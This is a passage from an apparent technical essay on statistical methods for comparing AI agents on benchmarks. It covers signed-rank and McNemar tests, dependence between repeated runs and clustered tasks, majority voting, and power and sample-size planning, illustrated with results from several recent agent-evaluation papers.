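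Parapar and colleagues will accept a slightly raised error rate in exchange for more discoveries, whereas Urbano wants the most powerful test that keeps to 5%. An error rate of 45% is hard to defend even by Parapar and colleagues' standard. Corrections for multiple comparisons, such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, don't help because they assume that the p-values are accurate.

### From search engines to agents

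Arawjo's simulations from September 2026 use data closer to agent evaluation, with fewer than 100 items and the kinds of score common in evaluating language models (pass or fail, ratings on a short scale, and numbers between fixed limits). Arawjo ran them to choose defaults for evalstats, a Python package that picks a test automatically. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. This cut-off is loosely based on the simulations, in which it was hardest to control Type I errors without losing power around that size. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap confidence intervals for sets this small. In retrieval, Smucker and colleagues and the 2019 simulations both found that the bootstrap's p-values tend to be too small, which is consistent with this warning.

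The package prefers non-parametric methods because the outputs of language models are rarely normal. Urbano's results suggest that this is a poor reason to choose the signed-rank test, since both tests worked adequately on data that were symmetric but not normal. Skewness causes fewer false rejections in small evaluation sets, but the rate is still too high. At a skewness of 1, it is about 9% with 50 items and 13% with 100, compared with 45% with 500.

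Using a language model to grade the outputs adds a second source of false positives, unrelated to symmetry. Arawjo found that running tests directly on such a judge's scores inflates Type I errors, and that for many numeric measures of agreement the risk peaks when the judge's agreement with human raters is "almost perfect". Judges tend to prefer longer or more confident answers, which can shift most of the differences in the same direction. Switching to the t-test would not remove this bias. Arawjo's remedy is to have people score some of the items, use those scores to estimate the judge's bias, and correct the test for it. evalstats includes a version of the signed-rank test that does this. Benchmarks that decide success by running code do not have this problem.

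None of the retrieval studies measured how skewed the per-task differences are on an agent benchmark, so their error rates may not apply there. Those error rates matter only when agents run each task several times or can earn partial credit, since the test is safe for single pass-or-fail runs.

Even a measured skewness wouldn't be enough to determine the test's error rate for agents, because so many tasks tie. Suppose two agents make three runs on every task of a large benchmark. B passes one more run than A on 30% of tasks, A passes all three and B passes none on 10%, and they tie on the other 60%. The average difference is zero and the skewness is −1.8. If an evaluator drew 100 tasks at random, the signed-rank test would find a significant difference about one time in six. With 500 tasks, it would find one about 40% of the time, usually in B's favour.

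For a search comparison with that much skewness and 500 queries, Urbano's table implies an error rate above 75%. The agents' rate is lower mainly because the test drops ties, leaving about 200 of the 500 tasks. The t-test would reject 5% to 6% of the time at either sample size.

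## What counts as an independent pair?

The signed-rank test assumes that the paired differences are independent, as they were in the previous section's simulations. It treats all sign patterns as equally likely, which is true only if the sign of one difference doesn't help predict the sign of another. Several runs of the same task usually violate this assumption, and groups of similar tasks can too.

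### Counting runs as pairs

Suppose two agents attempt 50 tasks once each. B alone solves ten of them and A alone solves three, so the exact p-value is 0.092. The evaluator then runs both agents on every task twice more and gets the same results. If each run counts as a pair, the split is 30 to 9 and the p-value is 0.001. The evaluator has learned that the agents are consistent, but hasn't compared them on any new tasks.

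Real reruns vary, so they add some information. Let τ² be the variance, from task to task, of the true gap between the agents. Let σ² be the variance of a single run's difference around the true gap for its task. With n tasks and k runs of each, the mean difference has a variance of

(τ² + σ²/k)/n

An analyst who treats the nk runs as independent pairs assumes (τ² + σ²)/(nk) instead. The true variance is larger by a factor of

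1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the differences from two runs of the same task. The table shows how often a test at the 0.05 level would then reject in a large sample if the agents are equally good on average across all tasks of this kind.

| Correlation between runs of a task | 3 runs per task | 10 runs per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 7% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 40% |
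| 0.9 | 24% | 52% |

Repeated runs on the same task give independent pairs only if the gaps between the agents' scores are independent. A hard task that lowers both agents' scores equally isn't a problem, because the effect cancels out in the subtraction. But if B beats A on the same tasks in run after run, the gaps within each task are correlated. Counting each run as a separate pair is then an error, and it gets worse with more runs per task.

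This assumes that the benchmark represents a wider set of tasks. If an evaluator cares only about these particular tasks, the variance of the mean difference is σ²/(nk). The run-level analysis overestimates this variance, so counting pass/fail runs as pairs is conservative. The same run-level p-value can therefore be good evidence that B is better on this benchmark but poor evidence that B is better on tasks of this kind.

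### Eighty-two tasks, three runs each

*AgentRewind* shows how much the choice can matter. It introduces a system that lets a stuck agent return to an earlier checkpoint, restoring its files and conversation history. The main evaluation uses 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements in a fixed order. A run succeeds if it meets all of them, and its checklist progress is the share it meets before the first miss.

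The rewinding agent is compared with three other agents. "Continue" keeps going from its current state after a failed check. "Restart with Experiences" starts again with notes on its earlier failures. "Safety Review" works like Continue, but a second model vets each action. Comparing the rewinding agent with each of the three, using two language models and two scores, gives twelve comparisons.

Every configuration ran three times. The analysis averages each agent's three runs of each task, subtracts one agent's average from the other's, and runs the signed-rank test on the 82 differences. In the results below, W is the smaller rank sum, r is the rank-biserial correlation, and the p-values include Holm's correction for twelve tests.

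| Score and model | Rival | Adjusted p | r | Non-zero differences | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success, GPT-5.4 | Continue | <0.0001 | 0.89 | 35 | 35.5 |
| | Restart | 0.031 | 0.57 | 23 | 59.0 |
| | Safety Review | <0.0001 | 1.00 | 54 | 0.0 |
| Success, GPT-5.4 mini | Continue | 0.0009 | 0.70 | 39 | 115.5 |
| | Restart | 0.102 | 0.34 | 30 | 154.0 |
| | Safety Review | 0.007 | 0.54 | 40 | 190.0 |
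| Progress, GPT-5.4 | Continue | <0.0001 | 0.91 | 36 | 29.0 |
| | Restart | 0.022 | 0.64 | 23 | 50.0 |
| | Safety Review | <0.0001 | 1.00 | 58 | 0.0 |
| Progress, GPT-5.4 mini | Continue | 0.002 | 0.57 | 53 | 307.5 |
| | Restart | 0.007 | 0.54 | 46 | 248.0 |
| | Safety Review | 0.007 | 0.52 | 53 | 347.0 |

The rewinding agent is ahead in every row, and eleven of the twelve leads are significant. The exception is its success rate on GPT-5.4 mini, which is 51.2% compared with 43.1% for Restart. Checklist progress on the same runs gives 46 non-zero differences instead of 30 and a p-value of 0.007, probably because partial credit separates runs that all count as failures under pass-or-fail scoring.

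As a check, *AgentRewind* also pairs individual runs, which gives 246 pairs per comparison. All twelve comparisons are then significant without correction, and the largest p-value is 0.0086. Changing the unit from tasks to runs cut the exception's p-value by a factor of more than eleven. The missing correction doesn't explain this drop, because Holm's method leaves the largest p-value in a set unchanged, so the exception's 0.102 is also its uncorrected value.

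The published lead of 51.2% over 43.1% is 20 runs out of 246. A split of 39 runs to 19 would produce that lead, and McNemar's test on that split gives a p-value of 0.0086, or 0.013 with a continuity correction. The paper's largest p-value from McNemar's test on runs is also 0.013. With this split, the lead is 2.63 standard deviations at the run level, against 1.64 at the task level. If the three runs of each task had been exact copies, the 2.63 would have shrunk to 1.52. The comparison is rough, because the task-level test also ranks the differences by size, but it suggests that the reruns added little independent evidence.

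The three runs weren't identical, even though the models ran at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable next token. Overall, 75% of the combinations of task, strategy and model ended the same way in all three runs. The share was 90% for Restart on GPT-5.4 and 49% for Safety Review on the same model.

Run-level pairing is also arbitrary, because run 1 of A has no particular connection to run 1 of B. Suppose A passes one of its three runs on a task and B passes two. If A's pass is paired with one of B's passes, the task yields one discordant pair, in B's favour. If it is paired with B's failure, the task yields three discordant pairs, two in B's favour and one in A's. Renumbering the runs can therefore change the p-value, even though each agent's average on the task stays the same.

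### Mean, majority vote or worst p-value

Averaging the runs is the usual way to get one result per task, and it keeps most of the information. But the averages don't show how many runs they include, so a task with three runs counts as much as one with thirty. Averaging also loses the protection against asymmetric differences that single pass/fail runs provide.

*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) uses a majority vote. Six language models each answered 268 questions three times. Each question requires the model to identify an unnamed entity from clues, find some of its properties and calculate a number from them. A model passes a question if at least two of its three answers are right. Each pair then consists of two pass/fail results, which suit McNemar's test.

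A vote exaggerates whatever an agent usually does. If an agent passes a task with probability p, it wins a three-run vote with probability

3p² − 2p³

A majority vote over three runs turns a 10% chance of a correct answer into 3%, and a 90% chance into 97%. On a hard benchmark, this discards many of the correct answers that weaker models give. Averaged over the runs, Qwen3-30B answered 10.0% of the questions correctly and Mistral-Small-3.2 answered 6.8%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. By majority vote, they got 21 and 17 questions right, a gap of 1.5 points. Lee and colleagues report a p-value of 0.522 for this pair, which is valid for the voted scores but doesn't test the gap in average accuracy.

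A majority vote can reverse a comparison. Suppose A passes 60% of its runs on three-fifths of the tasks and never passes the rest, while B passes 40% of its runs on every task. B has the higher mean, 40% against 36%, but A leads by about 39% to 35% on a majority vote of three runs. Voting makes sense if users will run the agent three times and accept the most common answer. They can do this when the answer is a number, but not for most code, because three runs rarely produce the same text.

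The remaining approach is to test each run separately and keep the largest p-value. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* for a system that plans household chores in two simulators, VirtualHome and ALFWorld. Their system uses no random sampling, so they ran it once, but they ran several rivals three times. For each of these rivals, they compare every run with their system's single run using an exact McNemar test, and report the least favourable of the three results.

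Testing each run separately and using the largest p-value is valid because each test has one result per task, and the largest p-value can fall below 0.05 only if all the p-values do. However, this method loses power as the number of runs grows. If each run alone had an 80% chance of detecting a difference, three independent tests would all detect it only 51% of the time, and ten would do so 11% of the time. Tests on the same tasks agree more often than independent tests, so the actual loss is smaller, but adding runs never increases power.

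Albinhassan and colleagues lost little by using the worst run, because most of their differences were huge. The most borderline result came from comparing the smallest version of their system, which solved 94.5% of the 200 VirtualHome tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash, which averaged 87.2%. The adjusted p-value was 0.123. Holm's method had multiplied the worst run's p-value of about 0.041 by three, because it was the third largest of 24. The result was therefore non-significant because of the correction for 24 tests, not the choice of the worst run.

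Their assumption that the system needs only one run is harder to accept. They list its run-to-run variation as zero because they consider it deterministic, but they didn't run it again to check. The planner searches for up to 250 seconds per task, so a slower machine could in principle give a different result. In *AgentRewind*, temperature-zero runs differed on a quarter of the combinations.

### Families of similar tasks

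Averaging the runs leaves one difference per task, but the tasks may be related. Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster, which in a software benchmark might be all the tasks from one code repository. If B handles that repository's tests better than A does, it will tend to win several of those tasks together. The earlier formula applies too, with k as the number of tasks in the cluster. With ten tasks in each cluster, a correlation of only 0.1 between differences in the same cluster raises the Type I error rate from 5% to about 16%.

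Clusters can be easy to miss. Lee and colleagues generate up to three questions about the same entity, using different formulas. A model that can't identify the entity from the clues will probably fail every question about it, but the McNemar tests treat each question as an independent pair.

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) accounts for clusters of related tasks in its statistical test. In each of the benchmark's 136 tasks, an agent configures software so that it runs as a working service. The tasks belong to 14 scenario families, such as repairing a broken container build, and tasks within a family share much of their structure. The families range in size from three to 18 tasks. Seven models each attempted every task once.

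The test compares two models, A and B, as follows.

1. For each task, record +1 if only A solves it, −1 if only B does and 0 if they tie.
2. Add up these values within each family.
3. Add up the family totals and divide by 136, which gives the difference in success rate.
4. Flip the sign of each family's total or leave it alone, in every possible combination. Fourteen families give 2^14 = 16,384 combinations.
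5. The p-value is the share of combinations that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

All tasks in a family flip together, which preserves any dependence among them. The method requires only that the families be independent of one another and that, if the models are equally good, swapping their labels on a whole family does not change the distribution of results.

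An invented benchmark of 30 tasks in six families of five shows the effect.

| Family | Only B solves | Only A solves | Family total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| All | 14 | 1 | +13 |

McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.001 for a split of 14 to 1. Flipping whole families instead gives a total of +13 or more in three of the 64 combinations: the observed one, the one where family 6 is also positive, and the one where only family 5 is negative. Doubling this for the opposite direction gives 6/64, or 0.094. This p-value is higher because it accounts for B's 14 wins coming from only five families.

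On the real benchmark, Gemini-3.6-Flash solved 102 tasks and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite solved 72. Of the 16,384 combinations, 24 produce a lead of 30 tasks or more, so the p-value is 0.0015. Gemini-3.6-Flash led Claude-Sonnet-5 by three tasks, and 9,728 combinations produce a lead of three or more, so the p-value is 0.59.

The result depends on how the evaluator groups the tasks. The evidence for a difference is very strong when the 14 families are the clusters, but inconclusive when the clusters are the four broader areas into which Ding and colleagues also group the families. Gemini-3.6-Flash's 30-task lead over Flash-Lite consists of 12 tasks in containers, 5 in orchestration (running several containers together), 11 in health monitoring and 2 in a group that combines all three. It leads in every area, but four clusters give only 16 combinations of signs, so the two-sided p-value can't be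 lower than 0.125.

The same problem would affect the 82 tasks in *AgentRewind*, which come from five existing benchmarks in groups of 28, 22, 18, 7 and 7. With only five groups to flip, the p-value could never fall below 0.0625, which would make the comparison useless. Two tasks also aren't obviously related just because they come from the same benchmark. A reasonable rule is to group tasks that share specific material, such as a repository, a template or a starting workspace, since an agent's advantage on one is likely to carry over to the others.

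### Signed ranks with clusters

Ding and colleagues flip the signs of raw differences, but the same idea works with ranks. Rosner, Glynn and Lee published a clustered version of the signed-rank test in 2006, for data such as measurements on both eyes of each patient. Their test ranks all the differences together by absolute size, ignoring the clusters, and gives each rank the sign of its difference. It then adds up the signed ranks within each cluster and treats the sign of each total as a single coin flip.

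Take the eight-task example from earlier, whose signed ranks were +5, +1, −2, +6, +3, +4, +7 and +8. Suppose tasks 1 and 2 come from one repository, tasks 3 and 4 from another, and so on. The four repository totals are 6, 4, 7 and 15, which add up to 32. The variance under the null hypothesis is the sum of the squared totals, 36 + 16 + 49 + 225 = 326, so

z = 32/√326 = 1.77

and the p-value is 0.076. The ordinary test uses the sum of the eight squared ranks, 204, which gives z = 2.24. With only four clusters, though, the normal approximation is poor. All four totals are positive, so the exact p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, compared with 0.023 for the ordinary exact test.

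Datta and Satten proposed a different test in 2008. It calculates W+ separately for every possible selection of one task from each cluster, then averages the results. The four repositories allow 16 selections. In eight of them, all four differences are positive. In the others, task 3 is a loss with rank 1 or 2. The average W+ is 9.25 out of a possible 10, against 5 under the null hypothesis. The test estimates the variance of this average from the variation between clusters.

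Because each selection takes one task per cluster, a repository with 50 tasks has the same weight as one with five. This matters when the gap between the agents depends on the size of the cluster. Suppose one repository supplies 55 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and nine others supply five each. B scores 0.2 higher than A on every task from the large repository and 0.1 lower on every other task. Averaged over tasks, B leads by 0.065, but averaged over repositories, A leads by 0.07. An evaluator interested in tasks like those on the benchmark, in the same proportions, should weight the tasks equally, while one who wants to know how the agents would do on a new repository should weight the repositories equally.

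### Runs and memories that link the tasks

Tasks with nothing in common can still depend on one another if something affects a whole run. Albinhassan and colleagues ran a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with reasoning mode on three times over the 200 VirtualHome tasks. Its success rate averaged 31.0%, with a standard deviation of 9.1 percentage points between runs. If the tasks had succeeded or failed independently within each run, the standard deviation should have been at most about 3.3 points, and three runs would vary this much by chance less than one time in a thousand.

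Something seems to have raised or lowered the results across a whole run. The cause might be the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, since each run had its own. It might also be a difference in the servers or settings.

That paper computes its confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples tasks and keeps the three runs of each task together. This handles repeated runs correctly, but it doesn't capture a swing that affects every task at once. The interval for the 9-billion-parameter model runs from 25.5% to 36.8%, which looks too narrow given how far apart the runs were. Keeping the largest p-value helps here because one lucky run can't produce a significant result by itself.

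An agent's memory can link tasks more directly. In *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents store what they learn in each episode and share the more general lessons with other agents, so later episodes can use them. If the memory keeps updating while the benchmark runs, a success on an early task can cause successes on later ones, and the order of the tasks affects the score. The paired differences are then not independent, even if every task is unique.

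An evaluator can avoid this by freezing the memory before the test. Every task then depends on the same stored experience, though, and that experience could have been different. To measure learning during the test, the evaluator would have to treat each full pass through the benchmark, starting from an empty memory, as one observation.

### Benchmarks and configurations as pairs

Sometimes each pair comes from a whole benchmark, much as each pair in Demšar (2006) came from a whole dataset. Demšar argues that the relevant variation is between datasets because researchers usually claim that a new algorithm works better on problems in general. Training the classifiers repeatedly on reshuffled versions of one dataset gives a better estimate of their scores on that dataset, but it doesn't provide new datasets.

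Demšar preferred the signed-rank test to the t-test for this purpose because a two-point gain on one dataset may not be equivalent to a two-point gain on another. Ranking the differences reduces that problem and limits the influence of a single dataset on which one classifier does extremely well or badly. Limiting the influence of extreme results can be a fault when comparing mean success rates, as the fifty-task example showed. It is more defensible when the pairs are datasets, since an average of scores on incomparable scales may not mean much.

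It is hard to find enough benchmarks for comparing agents. *AgentRewind* compares the rewinding agent with Continue under three harnesses and on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0. The rewinding agent's success rate is higher by 25.6, 23.2, 15.8 and 4.4 points. Four wins out of four give a p-value of 0.125, and the four comparisons aren't independent. All three harnesses used the same model and the same 82 tasks, and 28 of those tasks are rewritten versions of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks.

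Papers that test several models on several benchmarks seem to offer more pairs. Liao and colleagues evaluate their memory system on four benchmarks with more than one language model, averaging three runs for each combination. If a similar study used three models and four benchmarks, and the new method won in all twelve combinations, a signed-rank test that treated each combination as a pair would give a p-value of 0.0005.

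That figure would exaggerate the evidence because the three results on each benchmark share its tasks, and the four results for each model share that model's strengths. Flipping signs by benchmark would give a p-value of 0.125, and by model 0.25. The result would be good evidence that the method helps these models on these benchmarks, if the individual scores are precise, but much weaker evidence that it would help on a fifth benchmark or with a fourth model.

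Topics within a benchmark can be a better choice. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding et al., 2026) tests nine language models on 404 statistics questions in 18 topics, such as regression and survival analysis. It uses a Friedman test, which ranks the models within each topic and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. The p-value of 2.87 × 10⁻⁹ shows that the nine models aren't all equally good, as expected from overall scores ranging from 25.5% to 68.6%, but not which pairs of models differ.

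Their results for each topic allow a direct comparison of two models. Qwen2.5-72B answered 245 questions correctly and the smaller Qwen2.5-32B answered 209. The larger model was ahead on 13 topics, behind on three and tied on two. A signed-rank test on the 18 differences in accuracy gives a p-value of about 0.01. Flipping the signs of the differences in correct answers on each topic, as Ding and colleagues do with families, gives 0.019. The signed-rank test compares percentages, so the 11 questions on confidence intervals count as much as the 30 on causal inference, while the sign-flipping test gives each question equal weight. Both results apply to statistical topics like these 18, to the extent that topics chosen by the researchers can be treated as a sample.

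Scoring criteria are the least suitable pairs. Zhu and colleagues also include 30 open-ended modelling projects, for which agents write reports that a language model grades. The grading scheme has four headings, one of which covers four qualities, so it could yield seven scores. If an evaluator averaged each score over the 30 projects and one agent led on all seven, the signed-rank test would give a p-value of 0.016, the smallest possible with seven pairs. But the seven scores describe the same reports, and a judge that scores longer reports higher could raise all seven together.

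Such a result would apply to a population of grading criteria, which few people want to know about. It could come entirely from two or three projects where one agent did exceptionally well. To find out which agent would write the better report on a new project, the evaluator should average the seven scores for each report and treat each of the 30 projects as one pair.

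## How many tasks and runs does a comparison need?

A comparison with independent pairs and a suitable test can still have little chance of detecting a real difference. Its power depends on the size of the true difference, how much the paired differences vary and the number of tasks. Researchers conventionally plan for 80% power at the 0.05 significance level.

The observed gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed gap varies around the true one, so if the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all experiments will not find a significant gap. For 80% of experiments to find one, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total.

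Papers sometimes report the smallest gap that would be statistically significant as the smallest gap they can detect. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which compares ways of improving a small language model's answers, uses 150 paired questions and has a median standard error of 2.6 percentage points. It concludes that it can identify gaps of roughly five to six points. With that standard error, the test would miss a true gap of 5.1 points half the time, and the gap would have to be 7.3 points for 80% power.

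### One pass-or-fail run per task

Suppose each agent runs once on each of n tasks. Write ψ for the share of tasks that are discordant and δ for the true gap in success rate. Each paired difference is +1, −1 or 0, so the average of its square is ψ and its variance is ψ − δ². If the agents were equally good, the variance would be ψ. The significance threshold uses the variance for equal agents, while the spread around the true gap uses the actual variance, so 80% power requires

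δ = 1.96√(ψ/n) + 0.84√((ψ − δ²)/n)

Solving for n gives

n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

If 20% of a benchmark's tasks are discordant and B's true lead is 5 points, B alone solves 12.5% of tasks and A alone solves 7.5%. The formula gives (0.8765 + 0.3740)²/0.0025, or 626 tasks. About 125 of them would be discordant, and B alone would solve about 78 of those. The exact version of McNemar's test needs about 40 more tasks.

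| Discordant tasks | 2-point gap | 5-point gap | 10-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,960 | 312 | 77 |
| 20% | 3,923 | 626 | 155 |
| 30% | 5,885 | 940 | 234 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. With 500 tasks, SWE-bench Verified would have less than 80% power to detect a 5-point gap if 20% of tasks were discordant. In the *GameEngineBench* comparison of Claude Fable 5 with GPT-5.5, 26% of the 110 tasks were discordant. At that rate, a single comparison needs about 205 tasks to detect a 10-point gap, and with 110 tasks it can detect only gaps of about 14 points or more. Correcting for all 55 pairs of configurations multiplies the required number of tasks by about 2.2.

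### Agents that agree need fewer tasks

An evaluator who doesn't know the discordance rate can work from the two success rates, p and q, and the correlation ρ between the agents' results on the same task. Kotawala gives the formula

n = 7.85 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) − 2ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))) / (p − q)²

where 7.85 is 2.8 squared, before rounding. For 20% discordance and a 5-point gap, this gives about 620 tasks instead of 626 because it uses the actual variance for the significance threshold too. For success rates of 65% and 60%, the number of tasks falls quickly as the agents agree more.

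| Correlation | Tasks needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,468 |
| 0.3 | 1,028 |
| 0.5 | 735 |
| 0.7 | 441 |

Setting the correlation to zero is the same as ignoring the pairing. In 40 real comparisons between language models, Kotawala found that the unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. The paper attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's published formula accounts for pairing.

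Kotawala also warns against multiplying the sample size for measuring one agent's score by 1 − ρ. In the second row, this gives 515 tasks, which is half the correct number because the difference between two agents' scores contains the noise of both.

Kotawala judges existing leaderboards by dividing the number of questions by the number needed to detect a gap as large as the one observed, and calls the gap "unresolved" if the ratio is below 1. Eleven of the 40 gaps were unresolved, including all seven of 2 points or less but none above 5 points. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 difficult exam questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbours were unresolved. Allowing for clusters of questions on the same subject raised the count to six.

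For a single pair, this ratio contains the same information as the p-value. It reaches 1 when the gap is 2.8 standard errors, so a barely significant result, such as the HellaSwag comparison described earlier (p = 0.049), has a ratio of about a half. Kotawala's sample sizes seem to work in practice. For three real pairs with gaps of 6 to 10 points, the test detected the gap in 80% to 83% of random samples of the prescribed size.

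The number of tasks matters more than the choice among versions of McNemar's test. Kotawala ran simulations with a real gap sized to give 80% power. Median power was 79% for the normal approximation, mid-p and the bootstrap, and 76% for the exact and continuity-corrected tests. In the worst of the five settings, the exact and continuity-corrected tests fell about 10 points short of 80%.

### What extra runs buy

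The previous section gave the variance of the mean difference, with k runs of each agent on each of n tasks, as

(τ² + σ²/k)/n

where τ² is the variance of the true gap from task to task and σ² is the run noise. More tasks reduce both terms, but more runs reduce only the second, so the variance can't fall below τ²/n however large k becomes.

The required number of tasks is 7.85 × (τ² + σ²/k)/δ². In the example with 20% discordance and a 5-point gap, τ² and σ² add up to 0.1975. If σ² is four times τ², the required numbers of tasks are as follows.

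| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Total runs per agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 620 | 620 |
| 3 | 290 | 870 |
| 10 | 174 | 1,740 |
| Unlimited | 124 | unlimited |

Using three runs per task instead of one cuts the number of tasks needed by more than half but raises the total number of runs by 40%. For a fixed budget of runs, one run on each of many tasks always gives the smallest variance, so an evaluator should use new tasks while there are any left. Repeated runs can be the better choice when tasks are expensive to build or check. If preparing a task costs as much as c runs of both agents, the best number of runs per task is about √(cσ²/τ²). With c = 4 and the same noise ratio (σ²/τ² = 4), that is four runs per task.

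*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) is an extreme case, with 52 runs of each agent and model pairing on a single coding task. This design measures run noise on that task very precisely, but with only one task (n = 1), it can't show whether the ranking would hold on another.

Wang measured the ratio of the two variances. On a set of 500 maths problems, τ was typically less than half of σ for pairs of finished models, so τ² was typically less than a quarter of σ². For two series of training checkpoints that began from the same model, tested on SWE-bench Verified, τ was about a sixth of σ. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the lead from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Repeated runs help most when the agents are closely related, because the true gap between them then varies little from task to task.

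To estimate τ², the analyst has to subtract σ²/k from the variance of the observed differences across tasks, because that variance includes leftover run noise. The analyst should estimate σ² by dividing by k − 1 rather than k. In Wang's test with five answers per question, leaving out the correction produced an error of about 70% even with 2,000 questions.

### How much do agents vary between runs?

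Bjarnason and colleagues (February 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They paired three models with two harnesses at two sampling temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. Within a combination, the gap between the best and worst of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation of a single score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation.

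They then calculated that for 80% power at the 0.05 level, assuming the median standard deviation, each agent would need about 9 runs of the benchmark to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

The calculation behind these numbers uses only the variation between runs, so it treats the 500 tasks as fixed and sets τ² to zero in the formula above. If the tasks vary independently within a run, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies a σ² of about 0.225 for two agents. Two runs of the same agent would then disagree on about 22% of tasks, more than the discordance in the 626-task example. Adding variation between tasks, at Wang's two ratios, changes the number of runs required on the same 500 tasks.

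| Variation between tasks | 5-point gain | 2-point gain | 1-point gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (tasks fixed) | 2 runs | 9 runs | 36 runs |
| τ² = σ²/36 | 2 runs | 12 runs | about 1,900 runs |
| τ² = σ²/4 | 3 runs | impossible | impossible |

In the last row, no number of runs gives 80% power for a gap below 3 points. Detecting a 2-point gain on tasks of this kind would require at least 1,100 tasks. Nine runs are enough only if the claim is limited to these 500 tasks.

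I'd use this study for its noise estimates, not its scores. The agents solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks, using open models from 2025 that are well behind the best current ones. The noise estimates may not carry over exactly either, because the noise comes from tasks that an agent solves only some of the time. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent made eight runs on each of 128 tasks. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so all the variation between runs came from the other 35. Run noise was about a third of what a formula would predict if it treated every run as an independent coin flip with the same chance of success.

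With few tasks, one unlucky run can create a lead. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes two configurations that differed by 0.054 on a family of five tasks after a single run. One task, with a gap of 0.300, accounted for the whole lead. When Jarmak ran everything three times, that task's gap vanished and the overall lead fell to 0.0035. Jarmak recommends choosing δ before the experiment as the smallest improvement that would change a decision, such as whether to pay for a more expensive configuration.

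### When more tasks don't help either

If the claim is about the model and not the whole agent, adding tasks in one harness isn't enough, because the model that wins there may lose in another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks to estimate reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences likely to persist under new conditions. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete agents, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. Unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the models' reliability by no more than about 0.10. Testing more harnesses is the only way to reduce the variance that comes from models suiting particular harnesses.

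### Does the signed-rank test need more tasks than the t-test?

The sample sizes so far apply to McNemar's test and to tests of the mean. For the signed-rank test, the adjustment depends on its efficiency relative to the t-test, which is 0.955 for normal differences, as noted earlier. More generally, if B's advantage shifts every difference by the same small amount, the efficiency is

12v(∫f²)²

where v is the variance of the differences and f is their probability density. For differences spread evenly over an interval this is 1, and for the heavier-tailed double exponential distribution it is 1.5, so the signed-rank test would need only 67 tasks for every 100 that the t-test needs. In 1956 Hodges and Lehmann proved that it is never below 0.864 for any symmetric continuous distribution. The worst case is therefore about 116 tasks for every 100.

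Agent results don't meet the conditions of this guarantee. It requires the differences to have a density, which means no single value can have a positive probability, but with three runs per task the differences can take only seven values. It also requires an advantage to shift every difference, but tasks that both agents always pass, or always fail, stay tied.

The signed-rank test's efficiency relative to the t-test depends on the data and can be higher or lower than the classical figures. Suppose each agent makes three runs on every task and has about a 50% chance of passing each run. The efficiency is then 0.99 if the analyst drops the zeros before ranking and 0.97 if they are ranked with the other differences and then dropped. Suppose instead that half the tasks always tie and the other half have normally distributed differences, with B's advantage confined to that half. Dropping the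 zeros before ranking leaves the efficiency at 0.955, but ranking them lowers it to 0.80, below the classical minimum of 0.864. The test would then need about 126 tasks for every 100 the t-test needs. With the zeros ranked, the efficiency approaches the sign test's 0.64 as the share of ties grows. Recent versions of R rank the zeros when they calculate exact p-values, so this loss can affect an analyst who accepts the defaults.

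If each agent runs each task once and either passes or fails, the signed-rank test becomes McNemar's test. In that case, it has the same power as the t-test for small gaps between the agents. These figures assume that the per-task differences in score are distributed symmetrically.

### Power by simulation, and a warning from 2020

Simulation can replace these approximations. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) recommend assuming a true effect, simulating many datasets with that effect, running the planned test on each, and counting how often the result is significant in the right direction. For two agents, an evaluator could take each task's pass rate from a pilot study, raise B's rates by the smallest gain worth detecting, and simulate k runs per agent. The signed-rank test should use the same software and treatment of zeros as in the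 real analysis. Raising B's rates on only some tasks is probably more realistic than raising them equally on all tasks.

Card and colleagues applied the method to work in natural language processing, where researchers were competing over small gains on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. For three of the test sets, the average claimed improvement was well below the smallest one detectable with 80% power.

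| Test set | Items | Smallest detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |

Most of the papers had not reported a significance test on these sets, so Card and colleagues estimated what such a test would have found. They predicted that only 46% of the reported improvements came from comparisons with adequate power. These test sets are now dated, but many agent benchmarks are smaller than any of them except WNLI.

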